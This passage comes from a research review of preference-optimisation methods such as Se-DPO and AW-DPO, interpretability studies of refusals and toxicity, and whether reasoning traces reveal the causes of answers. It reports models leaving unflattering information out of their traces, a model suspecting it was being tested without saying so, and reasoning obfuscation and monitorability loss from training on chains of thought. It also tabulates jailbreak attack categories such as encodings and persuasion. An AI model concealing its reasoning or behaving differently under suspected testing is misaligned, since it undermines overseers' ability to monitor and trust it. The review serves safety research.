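| Llama-3-8B (ArmoRM) | 40.8% → 50.6% | 36.2% → 43.3% | 8.2 → 6.9 |
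| Llama-3.2-3B (ArmoRM) | 29.6% → 34.2% | 23.2% → 28.8% | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B (ArmoRM) | 40.8% → 44.4% | 26.4% → 29.6% | 8.0 → 7.9 |

Se-DPO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in every case, but it lowered the MT-Bench score of the larger Llama model. With PairRM labels, that model scored above 9 for writing and the humanities but only 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for coding. The paper gives no such breakdown for DPO, so Se-DPO may not have caused the weakness. With ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's responses were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but it still led on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length (47.4% compared with 38.2%).

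Two details make the gains less certain. With PairRM labels, the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those in the TGDPO paper, so the comparison probably combines separate experiments. The result also depends on when the credits start. On Llama-3.2-3B, the Arena-Hard win rate was 28.8% when credits began after 4% of training, but it was slightly below DPO's 23.2% when they began at once (22.1%) or after 20% (22.8%).

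The evidence that credit shifts during training is more relevant to interpretation. In a separate run, the researchers compared the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in training with the top 20% at the end. The two groups overlapped by only 33.6%. If this is the share of one group that also appears in the other, random selection would give 20%, so the early ranking only weakly predicted the final one. Ranking tokens by implicit reward in ordinary DPO gave a larger overlap of 56%. A list of the most important tokens therefore depends heavily on the stage of training at which it is made.

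The researchers conclude that credits must be updated as the model changes. When they fixed the credits at the end of the initial DPO stage, Llama-3-8B with PairRM labels scored 42.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.2% for Se-DPO. But that stage ends after 4% of training, when the implicit rewards have barely formed. Using fixed credits from a finished DPO run would be a fairer comparison.

The final credits give some information about which outputs changed, since they depend on how far each token's probability has moved. They also look sensible in the paper's examples, where variable names in code get more credit than comment markers, and line breaks can get extra credit in poems. But the credits use the size of the implicit reward and ignore its sign, so a high credit doesn't show whether the token was good or bad. The researchers acknowledge that token rewards are not unique, and they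 treat DPO's as a convention.

The meaning of a high credit is also unclear. The paper defines credit as $c_t = \beta/\beta_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the penalty for departing from the reference model at that token. A credit of 2 should then halve the penalty and leave the token freer to change. Apart from a normalising term, the token's reward under this objective is $\beta_t$ times its log-ratio, which equals $\hat r_t / c_t$. By this derivation, the loss should divide by $c_t$, but the published loss multiplies by it, so a credit of 2 corresponds to double the penalty. Anyone who used the credits to judge where the model was free to change could therefore conclude the opposite of what is true.

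### Do refusals depend on reasoning?

Researchers have to interfere with a model and see what changes to learn what produces a behaviour. Before designing AW-DPO, Hu and colleagues did this with existing chat models to find out whether refusals relied on the same parts of the network as reasoning.

They looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each head, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions using only that head's output. They then disabled the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes in the first 11 layers by setting those heads' weights to zero.

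| Chat model | Commonsense accuracy | Safe responses to the safety prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

Question-answering accuracy fell by about a third or more, while responses stayed as safe as before. Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals in these models do not depend on deep reasoning. The result fits that conclusion, but the way the heads were chosen weakens the evidence. Probes in the first 11 layers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Llama-2-7B has 352 heads in those layers, and each probe was tested on about 300 examples, so some heads would look better than the rest by luck. Hu and colleagues don't describe a control that disabled random heads, and disabling any tenth of the early heads might have damaged question answering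 just as much.

Even an accurate probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier studies of truthfulness in which researchers shifted a model's internal activations along different directions. Shifting them along the direction learned by a classifier changed the model's behaviour less than shifting them along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

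The safety test was also easy. The harmful prompts were mostly plain requests, which a model may recognise from a few words. The classifier Llama Guard judged whether the responses were safe, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense would probably pass. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that these models can respond safely to obviously harmful requests even when they cannot answer commonsense questions well.

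Hu and colleagues designed AW-DPO to make refusals depend on reasoning, so the natural next step would be to repeat the experiment on a model trained with it, which their paper doesn't do. If disabling the reasoning heads then made refusals fail, and disabling random heads did not, that would be good evidence that AW-DPO had changed the underlying computation.

In a simpler test, Hu and colleagues ended each prompt with a marker meant to make the AW-DPO version of Llama-3.2-3B skip its reasoning.

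| Requests | With reasoning | Reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 1.14% | 1.82% |
| Writing styles | 0.27% | 0.53% |
| Persuasion techniques | 0.09% | 0.50% |
| Encodings | 1.36% | 0.97% |
| Other languages | 0.73% | 0.91% |
| Average attack success rate | 0.58% | 0.76% |

This is good for robustness, since an attacker gains very little by suppressing the trace. At 440 prompts per attack, the averages amount to about 54 and 70 successes in 9,240 attempts. But it weakens the claim that the model refuses because of its written reasoning, since removing that reasoning should then have raised the attack success rate much more. The same base model with safety fine-tuning but no traces had an attack success rate of 11.3%, far higher than the AW-DPO model's rate even when that model was meant to skip its reasoning.

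Training on traces may still have been valuable, because learning to explain why requests are harmful could have changed the network so that it recognises them without writing anything down. The trace itself may also help, since successes in the persuasion results rose from about two to eleven, though these numbers are small. Hu and colleagues also don't report how often the marker worked, and a model that reasoned anyway would produce similar figures.

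A more informative test would keep the trace but change its conclusion, so that it described a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as dangerous. If the answer changed to match, the written reasoning would have a causal role; otherwise, the refusal would come from something else.

### What DPO changes inside a network

DPO's effect can look simple at the model's output. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates its effect on a choice between two next tokens as a shift in the model's final hidden state, along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Many different changes earlier in the network could produce that shift, and studies of toxic language show how hard it is to find the ones responsible.

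Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They found that training had bypassed the model's toxic capabilities without removing them, and they then restored the toxic behaviour. They attributed DPO's effect mainly to weaker activity in a few neurons that promote toxic words.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation on four models using activation patching. They set selected neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and measured how much less toxic the model's text became. The table shows how much of DPO's effect this reproduced.

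| Model | 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity | All neurons that DPO moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons accounted for little of DPO's reduction in toxicity, especially in the larger models. Most of the reduction came from small shifts spread over about half of the neurons studied, while the other half shifted slightly towards toxicity. Patching only the half that reduced toxicity could therefore lower it more than DPO did.

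Yang and colleagues changed the neurons and measured the result, which is the kind of evidence that a claim about computation needs. They also reproduced the effect without using the DPO model's activity. Adjusting 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction lowered toxicity, reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO on all four models, but somewhat worsened language quality. This supports their account but doesn't prove that DPO works the same way. They also measured toxicity along a single internal direction, and acknowledge that several directions may represent it.

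The changes inside the model were more complicated than the training text would suggest. A developer who saw toxic words in the rejected responses might expect training to weaken the neurons for those words. Putting weights on the words would strengthen that expectation without making it correct. Yang and colleagues studied ordinary DPO, so the internal effects of component weights remain to be tested.

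An internal change can also accompany a new behaviour without causing it, so measuring the change isn't enough to identify the cause. For *The Value Axis* (2026), researchers used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a particular word. They examined an internal direction that seems to encode whether the model is on the right track. In 44 of the models, the preferred word ranked highest on this direction more often than before training. But strengthening the direction on the preferred option in the prompt didn't make the models choose that option more often, while strengthening a different direction did.

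### Do reasoning traces reflect the causes of answers?

Weighting the reasoning might make a model easier to interpret because people can read the trace, but how much the trace reveals depends on whether the model needs it. In an April 2026 report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it has "little confidence" that any frontier model's trace gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. The report cites studies in which models left out important but unflattering information.

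Anthropic makes a weaker claim that it considers better supported. When a task takes many dependent steps, writing them down helps the model, so the trace probably contains the steps that help. Replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase didn't reduce its performance, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a hidden code in the wording. However, models can do a little better when they process meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, so the text doesn't show all of the computation. Anthropic considers this hidden computation much weaker than ordinary written reasoning.

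This distinction may explain the skipped-reasoning result. Recognising a harmful request may take too little work to need a written trace, whereas a long calculation usually needs one. Noticing a test may also take little work. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, interpretability tools detected a suspicion of being tested that Mythos Preview's reasoning did not mention.

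Models can do more and more without writing out their working. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) track several properties that let people oversee AI systems, and find that many are weakening, some faster than they expected. The institute's tests included mathematics problems that models had to solve without showing their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

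OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that models have difficulty controlling what their reasoning traces (also called chains of thought) contain. A trace can therefore be useful evidence about a model even when it is incomplete. But a sound trace before a refusal doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the refusal.

### Keeping rewards off the reasoning

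In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that training directly on reasoning can make it less informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call the ability to monitor reasoning traces fragile and ask developers to consider it when making training decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to keep reasoning traces out of the reward during reinforcement learning, but both have accidentally broken this rule. OpenAI describes the trace as a private space in which the model can think without punishment.

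OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) disclosed that graders had seen the models' reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. A new automated system found the error. OpenAI detected no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

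In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the evidence before publication and mostly agreed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood argues that these results make a large effect unlikely, but that the checks could miss a change in something the model rarely mentions.

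A technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced it to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other cases: a much smaller error with Opus 4.6 and one with Opus 4 that seems to have come from unclear priorities. It suggests that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the largest error. A random sample of that size would miss an error affecting 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries.

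AW-DPO deliberately trains on the reasoning, as do RAPO and SAVeR² through their rewards. There is good reason to do so when users can read the trace, which may contain dangerous detail. But a trace shaped to look safe is weaker evidence of what the model would otherwise have written. Hu and colleagues don't test whether AW-DPO made its traces less informative. Rewarding only the answer, as TARS does, avoids training the reasoning directly, although spillover from the answer can still alter it.

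### Weights as a record of intent

Defenders of component weights can reply that a record of what trainers intended is useful even if it doesn't explain the model. Component weights give developers and auditors much more to inspect than a response-level preference does. If a model starts refusing harmless questions, its developers can check whether the judge put heavy weight on cautious answers. An auditor could look for negative weights in AW-DPO, or for pairs whose weights change when someone rewords the judge's instructions.

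This defence is reasonable when the weights come from people or written criteria. Workers in the Fine-Grained RLHF experiment marked particular sentences as false or irrelevant, so their labels recorded where each problem was and what was wrong. The defence is weaker for Se-DPO, where a small network sets the credits to reduce the loss. Nobody chose each token's credit, so the credits mainly reflect how training went.

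Developers who want others to check their intentions should keep the original scores and the judge's instructions alongside the weights. In AW-DPO, harm differences of 0.1 for the reasoning and 0.8 for the answer give the same weights as differences of 0.01 and 0.08, even though the second pair of responses has almost nothing to correct.
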